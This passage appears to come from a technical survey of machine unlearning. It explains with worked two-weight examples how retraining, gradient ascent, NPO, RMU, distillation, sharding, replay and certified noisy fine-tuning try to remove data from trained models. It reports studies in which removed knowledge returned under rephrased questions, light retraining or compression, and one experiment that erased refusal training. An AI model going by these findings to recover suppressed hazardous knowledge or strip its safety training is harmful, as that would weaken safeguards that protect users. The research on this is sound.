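Block and colleagues therefore propose a different target, the simplest model that fits the retained set. If simplicity means small weights, the target in the example is easy to find. All the weights that fit C exactly lie on the line

w = s · (0.8, −0.6)

and the trained model is the point where s = 1.25. The smallest weights on the line are at s = 0, which is the retrained model.

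To find the line, the developer needs to know which changes of the weights leave the retained predictions alone. The gradient of the loss on C is the error times the gradient of the prediction. The error is zero, but the gradient of the prediction is still (0.6, 0.8), and any change at right angles to it leaves the prediction for C as it was. The method of Block and colleagues looks for the change Δ that solves

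minimise complexity(w + Δ), subject to Δ · ∇f(x) = 0 for every retained example x

where f(x) is the model's prediction for x. In their own version the objective also has a term that regularises the change. In the two-weight model the solution is Δ = (−1, 0.75), which takes the weights straight to (0, 0). The method needs the gradients of the predictions on the retained set, computed once at the trained weights.

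In a deep network those gradients change as the weights change, so the condition preserves the retained predictions only approximately, and only for small changes to the weights. Block and colleagues prove that their method deletes data exactly for some classes of model and approximately for others. It also outperformed existing methods in their experiments.

The new target equals the retrained model only when training leads to the simplest fit. If the two weights had started at (0.8, −0.6) instead of zero, they would already have fitted C, and retraining on C would have left them there even though a simpler fit exists.

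*Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) uses similar geometry when a developer has only a small part of the retained data. Its method, OrthoGrad, computes a separate gradient for each of these examples and removes any component of the deletion step that lies along those gradients. The step should then do little harm to the retained examples. In the two-weight model, it would have to follow the same line as before. The search for the smallest weights ends at (0, 0), but a method whose only objective is to raise the loss on A would not necessarily stop there.

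Neither idea carries over easily to the main training of a large language model. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens makes far more predictions than it has weights, so there may be few or no directions in which the weights can move without changing some of those predictions. Such a model also doesn't fit its data exactly, so further training on the retained set moves its weights. A perfect fit is more likely to be a problem after fine-tuning, when a large model has been trained several times on the same few thousand examples.

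### The order of training changes what a deletion step does

The order of training affects the final weights even in the two-weight model. If the model trains on A until it fits A and then on C until it fits C, the weights end at (0.64, −0.48). In the opposite order they end at (1, 0), because the starting weights already fit C, so only the training on A moves them.

We can try to delete A from both models with gradient ascent, which steps in the direction that raises A's loss, at the same learning rate of 0.5. In the first model, the error on A is −0.36, and each step multiplies it by 1.5, so the prediction for A falls from 0.64 to 0.46, 0.19 and then −0.215. In the second model, the error is zero, so the weights don't change. The gap between the two predictions therefore grows from 0.36 to 0.54, 0.81 and 1.215. The first model passes through the right prediction for A, 0, between the second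 and third steps, but by then its prediction for C has become wrong because the second weight is still −0.48.

This is the divergence between two training orders that Yu and colleagues proved for linear models. Their theorem assumes more weights than training examples and, at each stage, a penalty for moving away from the weights of the previous one. From some step of gradient ascent onwards, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on new inputs satisfies

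difference after t steps ≥ K · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where K and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the step size and how far apart the models were at the start. In the example ρ is 0.5, so the squared gap grows by a factor of 2.25 per step. Stopping early limits the damage but leaves the two models different, and the developer doesn't know which order would have suited her procedure.

In their language-model experiments, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five models, with about 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages that taught them to follow instructions, answer questions about fictional authors, solve mathematical word problems and refuse unsafe requests. The first three stages always came in the same order, while the refusal stage came first, second, third or last. The forget set was the refusal data. Deleting it makes a model less safe, but the experiment was about the effect of order.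 The table shows how far one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal, so higher numbers mean more forgetting.

| Model | Refusals taught first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
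| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

The two largest models were trained at half the learning rate of the others, which may be why most of their numbers are smaller. Within each row, only the order of training differs. In the largest Qwen model, refusals taught last even became more probable.

Yu and colleagues also tried two gentler methods that limit how much each step can change the model. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the model forgot the refusals least when it had learned them last. One possible reason, based on the two-weight model, is that a model that has just learned something fits it well, so its loss gradient on that material is small. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because some versions of the smaller Llama models started with nearly identical predictions, on both the refusals and the retained questions, and still diverged within a few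 steps.

The side effects also depended on the order. In the 13-billion-weight Llama model, the change in accuracy on maths problems after gradient ascent differed by 24 percentage points between the most and least favourable orders, and in the largest Qwen model it differed by 28. Changing the learning rate did not remove the divergence.

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether making a model forget one wording of a harmful answer also makes it forget another. They paired each of 40 unsafe requests with a refusal and two harmful answers that differed only in wording. They taught these in six different orders to a Llama model with 3 billion weights, then used gradient ascent on one of the two wordings. In four of the orders, only that wording became improbable, and the model could still give the same harmful answer in the other wording. In the remaining two, both wordings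 became less likely than the refusal. A developer who tested the method on a model trained in one order could therefore misjudge its effect on a model trained in another.

Yu and colleagues conclude that a deletion method can have at most two of three properties: using only gradients on the forget set, working without knowledge of the model's history, and matching the retrained model. The proof covers only gradient ascent on linear models, so the conclusion for language models rests on the experiments. The conclusion does not apply to methods that use retained data or prepare for deletion during training.

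### What the developer could keep

With the retained set, the developer can find what training discarded, such as the next smallest number or a second source for the address. She can also compute the directions in which the weights can change without changing predictions on the retained data. To know which retrained model to aim for, she also needs a record of the order of the training stages. If she has a checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, from before the model was first trained on the post, she doesn't need to work out what to remove, because she can resume training from there on the retained data. She could use a log of the batches to find how far back to go. The remaining difficulty is the computation needed to repeat the later training.

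Someone who has downloaded an open model usually has none of these things and faces all of the obstacles. The woman who asked for the deletion cannot confirm from the new weights that her post is gone, even if the developer's records are complete. She has to rely on the developer or on an auditor who watched the work.

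## Removing information from a finished model by training it further

A developer who cannot afford to retrain can train the finished model a little more, with an objective that makes it worse on the forget set. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did, and most research on unlearning in large language models has focused on such methods. The developer needs the weights, the forget set and usually some retained data.

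### Gradient ascent and why it runs away

The simplest method flips the sign of the training step:

w_new = w_old + η · ∇L_forget(w_old)

Here L_forget is the average loss on the forget set. Each step lowers the probability the model assigns to the forum post, including the woman's address. The idea is that gradient ascent should undo what gradient descent did when the model was trained on the post.

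Descent slows down as the error shrinks, but ascent does not, because the loss on a token, −ln p, grows without bound as the token's probability p approaches 0. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of −ln p with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p. If the model gives the next piece of the address a probability of 0.9, the push on its score has size 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 the push is 0.99, and it stays close to 1 as the probability falls further. Ascent therefore pushes hardest when the model has already stopped predicting the address, and these updates change weights that other text depends on.

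Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their original values in proportion to the number of steps. They also tested ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat with TOFU, a benchmark of 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. A model first learns about all the authors, then must forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The benchmark's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without those authors. Zhang and colleagues counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

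When a model had to forget two authors, gradient ascent scored best at the sixth step and then quickly got worse. With 10 or 20 authors, its score never reached 0.05. The model's general ability collapsed and its answers turned into gibberish.

Stopping early would help if the developer knew when to stop. The right moment is when the model responds to the post as the retrained model would, but she has no retrained model to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best stopping times, which is unsurprising because the effect of ascent also depends on the order of the original training data.

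### Ascent combined with descent

The usual repair is to train on retained data at the same time:

minimise L_retain(w) − L_forget(w)

The forget term still has no limit, but a model that drifts towards gibberish now has a high loss on the retained data, which pulls the weights back. This works only if the developer can raise the loss on the forget set without raising it on the retained set. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that she often can't, because the two sets are statistically dependent. They come from the same source and share features, so weights that help with one set also help with the other.

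Suppose a developer has to delete 1,000 photographs, picked at random, from an image classifier's training data. To the retrained model these are simply new photographs, and it should classify them about as accurately as any others. For n deleted photographs, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues state this as

Pr[accuracy on the forget set differs from accuracy on new data by ε or more] ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

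A retrained classifier that gets 90% of new photographs right should also get about 90% of the deleted ones right. With 1,000 deleted photographs, the chance that the two figures differ by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. Gradient ascent is meant to push accuracy on the deleted photographs as low as possible, which makes the model less like the retrained one. It also makes the model worse on new photographs, because they look like the deleted ones.

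Random forget sets are an extreme case, so Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analysed logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature. Consider a feature that always points to the correct label. Examples with the feature contribute e^(−w) to the loss, which is easier to analyse than the usual logistic loss, and there is a penalty of (λ/2)w² on the weight. If examples with this feature share no others, the weight settles where

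w · e^w = q/λ

For ordinary training, q is the share of training examples that have the feature. For ascent combined with descent, q is the share in the retained set minus the share in the forget set. Suppose the feature appears in 300 of 900 examples in the retained set and 20 of 100 in the forget set, and λ is 0.1.

| | q | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.320 | 1.08 |
| Retrained model | 0.333 | 1.10 |
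| Ascent combined with descent | 0.133 | 0.68 |

Deleting the forget set makes the feature slightly more common in the remaining data, so retraining raises the feature's weight, but the combined method lowers it from the first step. Stopping the method earlier or later can't fix this, and the developer would have done better to leave the model alone. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the feature is no more common in the forget set than in the retained set.

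If the feature instead appears in 60 of the 100 deleted examples, retraining lowers the weight from 1.15 to 1.10. The combined method starts in the right direction, but q is now −0.267, for which the equation has no solution, so the weight passes 1.10 and keeps falling.

Further training on the retained set doesn't always repair the damage. In another of their examples, a small nonlinear classifier has 14 training points, and its best boundary gets 13 of them right. Four of the points share a position, and the developer has to delete two of them. A retrained model keeps the old boundary and gets 11 of the remaining 12 right. In the combined method, ascent on the two deleted points cancels descent on the two retained points in the same position, so the model trains as if all four had been deleted. This leads to a different boundary, which gets only 10 of the 12 right. That boundary is a local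 minimum, where every small change raises the loss, so more training can leave the model stuck there.

Experiments on real image classifiers gave similar results. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones on CIFAR-10, for several forget sets and many settings of the methods. Most runs of ascent, with or without descent, either barely changed the network or ruined it. Some runs did well when the forget set was just ten random pictures, but choosing the learning rate and stopping point required a comparison with the retrained networks. For one forget set, containing 0.2% of the data, ascent with descent got closer to the retrained networks without breaking the model, using about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

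The dependence is probably weaker when the forget set is unlike everything else, such as the biography of a single invented author. But a forum post containing an address shares its language, and perhaps its street and town, with a lot of text the developer wants to keep.

### Damping the push

Zhang and colleagues kept the basic idea of ascent but replaced its loss with one that has a floor. Their method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises

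(2/β) · average of ln(1 + (p/p_old)^β)

where p is the probability the current model gives to an answer in the forget set, p_old is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As p approaches zero, so does this loss. Its gradient is the gradient from plain ascent multiplied by

2(p/p_old)^β / (1 + (p/p_old)^β)

At the start, p equals p_old and the factor is 1, so the first step is ordinary ascent. With β = 1, the factor falls to 0.18 when the answer is ten times less probable than at the start, and to 0.002 when it is a thousand times less probable. With a smaller β the damping sets in later, and as β approaches zero the method approaches ordinary ascent.

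In the simple classifier, the distance NPO moves the weights from their starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. On TOFU, NPO combined with a retain loss was the only method that could make the model forget 20 authors with a forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of its general ability. With some tuning, it could make the model forget half of TOFU's authors, or even 90%. The model's answers about the forgotten authors were fluent and wrong, roughly as one would expect from a model that had never read about them.

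NPO prevents collapse, but it can still remove too much or too little, because its damping is based on the original model's probabilities rather than the retrained model's, which determine the correct amount. If the woman's address also appears in a public register in the retained set, NPO still lowers the address's probability unless the retain loss happens to cover the register. The damping also depends only on the wording in the forget set, so once that wording is improbable, the downward push on its probability fades, whatever else the weights still hold.

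### Scrambling what the model computes about a subject

For a whole subject, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, a developer may not be able to list every answer she wants gone. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations inside the network instead. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe its objective as the sum of two squared distances:

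minimise (average of ‖h(x) − r‖² over forget text) + (average of ‖h(x) − h_old(x)‖² over retained text)

Here h(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer, h_old(x) for the original model's activations at the same layer, and r for a vector in a random direction. After training, the later layers receive something close to r when the text is about the unwanted subject, and nearly their usual input otherwise. Unlike ascent, RMU has a definite target, so training doesn't keep pushing the model further from its original state without limit. A related method that maximises entropy also has a definite target, since it trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on forget text.

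Separating the subjects is difficult because the same layer handles both. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic and then tried to make it forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. RMU left it with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems, but only 62% on the wanted ones. Maximising entropy left it with 1.3% on the unwanted problems and 80% on the wanted ones. RMU also does not aim to match the retrained model, which would compute something ordinary from text about an unfamiliar subject.

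Damage to other knowledge can be hard to spot. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated test questions to look for losses of harmless knowledge that standard benchmarks had missed. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of the questions, all of which the original model could answer. The questions were designed to find such gaps, so ordinary users wouldn't see this error rate.

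### What changed questioning recovers

Scores on the standard tests keep improving. On TOFU, *BLADE* (2026) and one competing method consistently cut the probability of the answers meant to be forgotten to 0.01 or less without harming the model's other abilities. But these tests mostly use the questions in their original wording.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared six methods in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on all 200 TOFU authors. Two of the methods leave the weights unchanged and only add something to the model's input. Their forget quality was mediocre when the model had to forget two authors and fell below 0.01 when it had to forget twenty. For the four methods that change the weights, the researchers then questioned each unlearned model about the two forgotten authors in eight altered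 ways. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Answers recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO (a simplified NPO) | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO (NPO plus training on plausible false answers) | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

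The two columns differ partly because of what forget quality measures. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference between the unlearned and the retrained model, and with two authors the test uses just 40 questions. The share of questions scoring below some value would have to differ by about 30 percentage points between the models before the p-value dropped under 0.05. Even the most direct of the eight forms of questioning recovered between 77.5% and 82.5% of the answers, so direct questions were enough to reveal information that the standard score had missed.

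The recovery rates are probably too high. When one of the researchers checked ten responses by hand, the automatic verdict was right for seven, and two of the three mistakes were false answers counted as recoveries. Gupta and colleagues also give no rate for a retrained model, which would get some questions right by guessing. For example, one of the two authors has the surname Al-Kuwaiti, and the correct birthplace is Kuwait City. But guessing can't explain how an NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how the other author's parents had influenced his writing.

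Simply translating the questions into seven other languages recovered only 2.95% of the answers, but that figure comes from a different measure, based on shared words, which nobody had checked against human judgement. A model can therefore appear to have forgotten nearly all the information in one kind of test and very little of it in another.

Results on TOFU may be too favourable to unlearning. Models learn about TOFU's fictional authors in a short final round of fine-tuning, while most real deletion requests concern material from the main training. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger compared the two situations, and their results suggest that tests on facts from late fine-tuning overestimate how well unlearning holds up.

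### How quickly the information returns

Someone with a copy of the weights can train the model as well as question it. Several groups have reported that a little further training restores much of what an unlearned model seemed to have lost. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, reports that routine compression can have a similar effect, perhaps because rounding the weights cancels small changes.

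Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some of these tests supply so much new information that they teach the model the subject again. A model that shows knowledge of the subject after such a test may have learned it during the test rather than kept it from before. To tell the difference, a researcher needs to give the same training to a model that never knew the subject and compare the two.

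Lee and colleagues trained one language model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two gave practically the same outputs. By any test of its answers, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. Yet when both models were trained on Korean again, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. Models trained on arithmetic behaved the same way.

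A model with two weights can show how a deleted answer can be relearned quickly. Let the prediction be u · v · x, with x = 1 and a target of 1. Training has brought both weights to 1, and someone then "deletes" the answer by setting u to 0. The model now predicts 0, almost the same as a fresh model with both weights at 0.1, which predicts 0.01. Both are then trained on the target with a learning rate of 0.5. After two steps, the first model predicts 0.84 and the fresh one 0.05. The first model learns faster because the gradient for u is the error times v, and the deletion left v at 1.

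Most unlearning methods for language models adjust outputs. Lee and colleagues tested the best case for such methods by having a model copy the outputs of another that had never been exposed to Korean, and much of the ability to speak Korean still remained in the first model's weights. Matching the predictions of a model retrained without the unwanted data is therefore a weaker goal than matching its weights. The difference matters most for openly released models, because anyone can train them further.

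### Training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs

The same experiment suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues also trained a model that started with random weights (the student) to reproduce the English-only model's outputs, a method called distillation. The student learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Because a student learns only from another model's outputs, it cannot acquire information in that model's weights that has no effect on those outputs.

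In practice the developer has no model to copy that was never exposed to the unwanted subject, but she can suppress the subject with one of the usual methods and then distil the result into a fresh model. Lee and colleagues tried this with ascent combined with descent, with RMU, and with entropy maximisation. In every case the fresh model relearned the subject more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model retrained without the data. The results were weakest for RMU on arithmetic, where the unlearned model was already poor.

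Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version that starts from damaged weights:

w_student = (1 − α) · w_unlearned + α · β · noise

With α = 0 the student is the unlearned model itself. With α and β both at 1 it is a completely fresh network. The student then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it has recovered at least 95% of that model's performance on the retained material, or has gone through the training data once. The more damage the developer does, the more slowly the unwanted ability returns and the more computation the repair takes. (The noise here comes with no proof of deletion, unlike the noise in certified methods.)

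At its strongest setting, this version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires someone to find every unwanted document. This is a large advantage when a subject is scattered across millions of pages. It helps little with the forum post, because the developer already knows which document to leave out and would save at most 40% of the computation needed for retraining.

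These figures come from small models. Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The model then relearned both more slowly, but it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

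Distillation also passes on whatever the unlearned model's outputs still reveal. If that model gives the woman's true address a slightly higher probability than other addresses, the student could learn to do the same.

### Repeated requests

A real service would keep receiving deletion requests, and its developer would apply her unlearning method to the same model repeatedly. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, tested this on image classifiers with five unlearning methods. In one series, each request covered a random 1% of the training pictures, and in another, each covered a whole class, such as all the pictures of one kind of object.

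The methods became less effective as requests accumulated. In the random series, the accuracy that remained on the last forget set was about 33.2% higher, on average, than when the same method handled a single request. With whole classes, three of the five methods also removed less and less. The other two kept deleting new classes fairly well, but the network regained its ability to recognize classes they had deleted earlier, although it had not seen those pictures again. With SalUn, a method that changes only the weights it identifies as most relevant to the forget set, most of the classes came back between about the 35th and the 60th request.

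The evidence from forgetting whole classes is more convincing than the evidence from forgetting random pictures. Shi and colleagues treat lower accuracy on the forget set as better forgetting. That is right for whole classes, because a network retrained without a class should hardly ever recognise it. For random pictures, though, the target is the accuracy on new pictures, as Mavrothalassitis and colleagues pointed out. Higher accuracy on the later sets of random pictures therefore shows that the methods had less effect, but not necessarily that the result was further from the retrained model.

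Shi and colleagues explain the decline with a linear model. Ascent multiplies errors, as it did in the two-weight model when each step made the error on A 1.5 times as large. If successive forget sets share a direction in the space of weights, and ascent outweighs descent along it, the multiplications build up. After t requests, any component v of the original weights along that direction has grown to at least

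(1 + ρ)^t · ‖v‖

where ρ is the smallest growth per request. At a ρ of 0.05, sixty requests would multiply it by almost 19. For the weights to stay within bounds, something has to counteract the growth. The later updates can become smaller along the shared direction, in which case the network forgets less with each request. Or they can point the opposite way, which partly reverses earlier deletions.

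The growth has been proven only for linear models and for networks that behave almost like them. The claim that it causes these two failures in real networks is an interpretation, though measurements support it. The updates shrank as the requests accumulated. For classes that came back, the updates had almost no component along the shared direction, while the updates for the requests around them switched between opposite directions along it. The theorem explains less well why one of the five methods also weakened, because that method only continues training on the retained set, with no ascent. All the experiments used image classifiers, so it is not yet known how soon a language model would have the same problems.

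A developer could avoid stacking deletions by returning to the original weights for each request and deleting everything requested so far in a single run. The forget set would then grow with every request, and she would have to keep a copy of the original weights, which still contain all the information she was asked to delete.

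## Training procedures that keep deletion possible

A developer can prepare for deletion requests while training a model. She can confine each document's influence to a small part of the system, or save enough information about the training run to repeat it from any point. If she does neither, she can later add noise to mask the document's remaining influence. These methods don't change the network's architecture, but she has to keep the training data that isn't being deleted.

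### Splitting the data

In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" training. The developer randomly divides the training data into parts called shards and trains a separate copy of the network on each. The copies never exchange updates. Each copy classifies a new picture separately, and a majority vote determines the final answer. Because a training example affects only the copy trained on its shard, retraining that copy without the example achieves exact unlearning.

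With 20 shards, one deletion requires retraining on 5% of the data. Slicing reduces this further. The developer divides each shard into, say, ten slices, trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on up to all ten, and saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice. To delete an example, she returns to the checkpoint from before its slice came in and repeats the later stages. If every stage makes the same number of passes, the ten stages cost 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units. Deleting an example from the last slice costs 10 of these units, but deleting one from the first slice costs all 55. With R slices, the average share of the shard's training that she has to repeat is

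2/3 + 1/(3R)

or 70% for ten slices. One deletion therefore costs on average 70% of 5%, which is 3.5% of full training. Adding more slices hardly helps, since the average never falls below two thirds.

Several requests at once are much more expensive, because they usually fall in different shards. If K requests fall at random among S shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

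If 20 requests fall at random across 20 shards and are handled together, 64% of the shards need retraining on average. With 60 requests, the share is 95%. Handling the 20 requests one at a time would take more computation, because each retrains 5% of the model and together they equal a full training run (without slicing). Bourtoule and colleagues cite work from Google suggesting that roughly one record in a million draws a deletion request. At that rate, a collection of 600,000 pictures would draw less than one request and a billion web pages would draw about 1,000. With 1,000 requests, 20 shards would save nothing unless the requests were concentrated in a few of them.

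A developer who knows which people are likely to request deletion can group their data into a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this by simulating users in three countries with different request rates. The model had to be retrained on fewer examples, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards, probably because the shards were unequal in size.

### Why sharding costs accuracy

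On simple tasks, sharding reduces accuracy only slightly. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 requests on shopping records 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.5 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) tested up to 200 shards, at which accuracy was 1.4 points lower than with 5 shards on census records and 2.2 points lower on film reviews.

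SISA did much worse on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Bourtoule and colleagues found that it lost 19 points of accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's five best guesses. It also handled 39 deletion requests only 1.36 times as fast as retraining. ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs per class, so each of the 20 networks trained on only about 64 per class. Averaging the networks' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered around four points.

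Voting is especially bad for rare examples. If the data contain one photograph of an unusual bird, only one network trains on it, and the other 19 can outvote that network. Sharding should therefore lose many of the labels that, in Feldman's theory, an accurate learner has to memorise.

The loss of accuracy is smaller if all the copies start from a network already trained on public data. With ten shards and a network pre-trained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, fell by about four points. But this method can delete only what the copies learned after pre-training.

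Sharding a large language model requires storing all the models and checkpoints, retraining, and running every model for every answer, as *DP2Unlearning* (2025) points out. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Twenty of them with ten checkpoints each would take 3.2 terabytes, and producing each token would take 20 times as much computation. Each model would also have learned from only a twentieth of the text. The survey *SoK* (2026) notes that using fewer shards reduces these demands but increases the computation needed for each deletion. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, calls such methods "rarely practical" for modern language models, partly because they need specialised training pipelines. Sharding also helps less with text that many websites have copied, since the copies end up in many shards.

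### Replaying the training run

A language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, in one long run. A developer who saves checkpoints during the run can delete a document without splitting the data into shards, by going back to the last checkpoint before the document first appeared and repeating the rest of the run without it.

The checkpoint has to include the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights. In AdamW, a document's gradient stays in these averages and affects updates for a while after the step on that document. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model was trained on it, and suggested this momentum as a possible cause. Removing only the update made on the document itself would miss its effect on later updates.

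In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built a replay system for language models and tested whether it could repeat a training run exactly. For each small group of examples processed together, the system logs the examples and their order, the random seed, the learning rate, and which update the group contributed to. When a deletion request arrives, the system loads the last checkpoint from before the first update that used a deleted example. It then repeats the run from there, replacing each deleted example with a blank that adds nothing to the loss.

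The largest test continued the training of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, then used replay to delete a random 5% of the new examples. Every weight in the replayed model was identical to the corresponding weight from a separate reference run without those examples, and the optimiser's state matched too. A smaller Pythia model and a Llama model with about a billion weights gave the same result. The reference run used mostly the same code as the replay, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake in the shared code.

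The log for the largest model took up only 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. Checkpoints make up nearly all the storage, and a hundred of that size would need 1.1 terabytes. Computation is a larger problem than storage, since replaying the run without the random 5% took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the 3,183 seconds of the original run.

Early data take the most computation to remove because every later update started from weights that the data had already changed. In a test with the smaller Pythia model, the run had 1,266 updates and a checkpoint every 250. Deleting 20 examples from early in the run meant repeating all of it. Deleting 203 examples meant repeating 80% of the run if they came from the middle and 41% if they came from late in the run.

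When requests are scattered, the earliest one decides the cost. For m deleted examples at random positions in a single pass through the data, even with a perfectly placed checkpoint, the expected share of the run to repeat is about

m / (m + 1)

With replay, a developer has to repeat half the training run on average to delete one example, and 95% of it to delete 20. SISA with 20 shards would repeat only 64% of the training for the same 20 requests, and slicing could reduce that further. Replay requires even more retraining after several passes through the data. After five passes, a developer would have to repeat at least four fifths of the run to delete any example, because every example has appeared by the end of the first pass.

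Exact replay makes a deletion easier to audit, though a developer can delete something without producing an identical copy. But Abdullah X notes that the system's integrity checks don't protect against an operator who replaces both the records and the checksums. The log also keeps the identifiers of deleted examples, and those identifiers could be personal data. The developer would also have to replace every later checkpoint, because each one still contains what she was asked to delete.

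These tests ran on a single graphics processor with fixed software, and they covered only short additional training of finished models. Large models train on thousands of processors at once, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change how the results are rounded. Nobody has yet shown an exact replay of a large model's original training in this way.

### A cheaper use of old checkpoints

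Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use a checkpoint without repeating the run. They take a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set, train it briefly on that set, and record how the weights change. They then subtract this change from the finished model:

w_unlearned = w_final − α · (change from the forget set) + β · (change from a sample of retained data)

The developer chooses α and β. The amount of computation depends on the size of the forget set, because the retained sample is equally small. On several benchmarks, including TOFU, the method often did better than methods that use only the finished model. Checkpoints saved close to the point where the model trained on the forget set worked best, but some from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier still helped.

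The subtraction can't undo the deleted data's effect on later training. In the two-weight model, training on A and then on C took the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (0.64, −0.48). Training the original checkpoint on A again gives the change (1, 0). Subtracting α = 0.64 times that change brings the prediction for A to 0, as it should be, but leaves the weights at (0, −0.48). The second weight moved only because training on C compensated for the effect of A. Replay from (0, 0) on C alone leaves both weights at 0, the same as in the retrained model.

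### Blurring the past with noise

Certified unlearning by noisy fine-tuning works on a model trained in any way, so the developer does not have to prepare for it beyond keeping the retained set. In the version by Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, she first shrinks the weights, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most C₀. She then trains on the retained set with the update

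w_new = w_old − η · (clipped gradient + λ · w_old) + noise

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C₁, the λ term is weight decay, and the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of σ.

Suppose an observer sees the resulting weights and wants to know whether the model was trained on item A. In the two-weight model, the first weight was 0.875 after three steps on A and would have been 0 without them. Fine-tuning on B changes neither value. If each step also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the observer can still guess the starting value correctly 93% of the time after one step. The noise accumulates while the gap between the two possible values stays the same. After 100 steps, the total noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the observer is right only 56% of the time, little better than chance. Weight decay would also shrink the gap. Training on B keeps correcting the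 second weight, which B needs.

In a real network, two models that start from different weights also get different gradients, which could drive them further apart. Clipping limits how far they can separate at each step. Without weight decay, Koloskova and colleagues proved that T steps give an (ε, δ) guarantee, for all but very large ε, if

σ² = 9 · ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T)

At first, adding steps reduces the noise needed per step, because each step has to hide less of the original difference between the models. Beyond T = C₀/(ηC₁), the noise has to increase again, because the gradients can separate the models faster than additional steps can hide the difference.

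The guarantee is relative to a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps, not an ordinary retrained model. It therefore limits what the model can still reveal about the forget set but doesn't ensure that the model performs well. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retained set afterwards recovers some of the lost performance without weakening the guarantee.

Koloskova and colleagues tested a network with about 20,000 weights on CIFAR-10, deleting a tenth of the pictures with a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The network needed 10 passes through the retained data to reach 40% accuracy and 23 to reach 50%, while retraining from scratch took 18 and 30 passes respectively. They also deleted data from only the last few layers of a network pre-trained on public pictures. It reached 60% on CIFAR-100 after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining those layers. A version trained with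 differential privacy never got above 20% within 50 passes, even with a much weaker guarantee (ε = 50), because its noise has to grow with the number of examples to be deleted.

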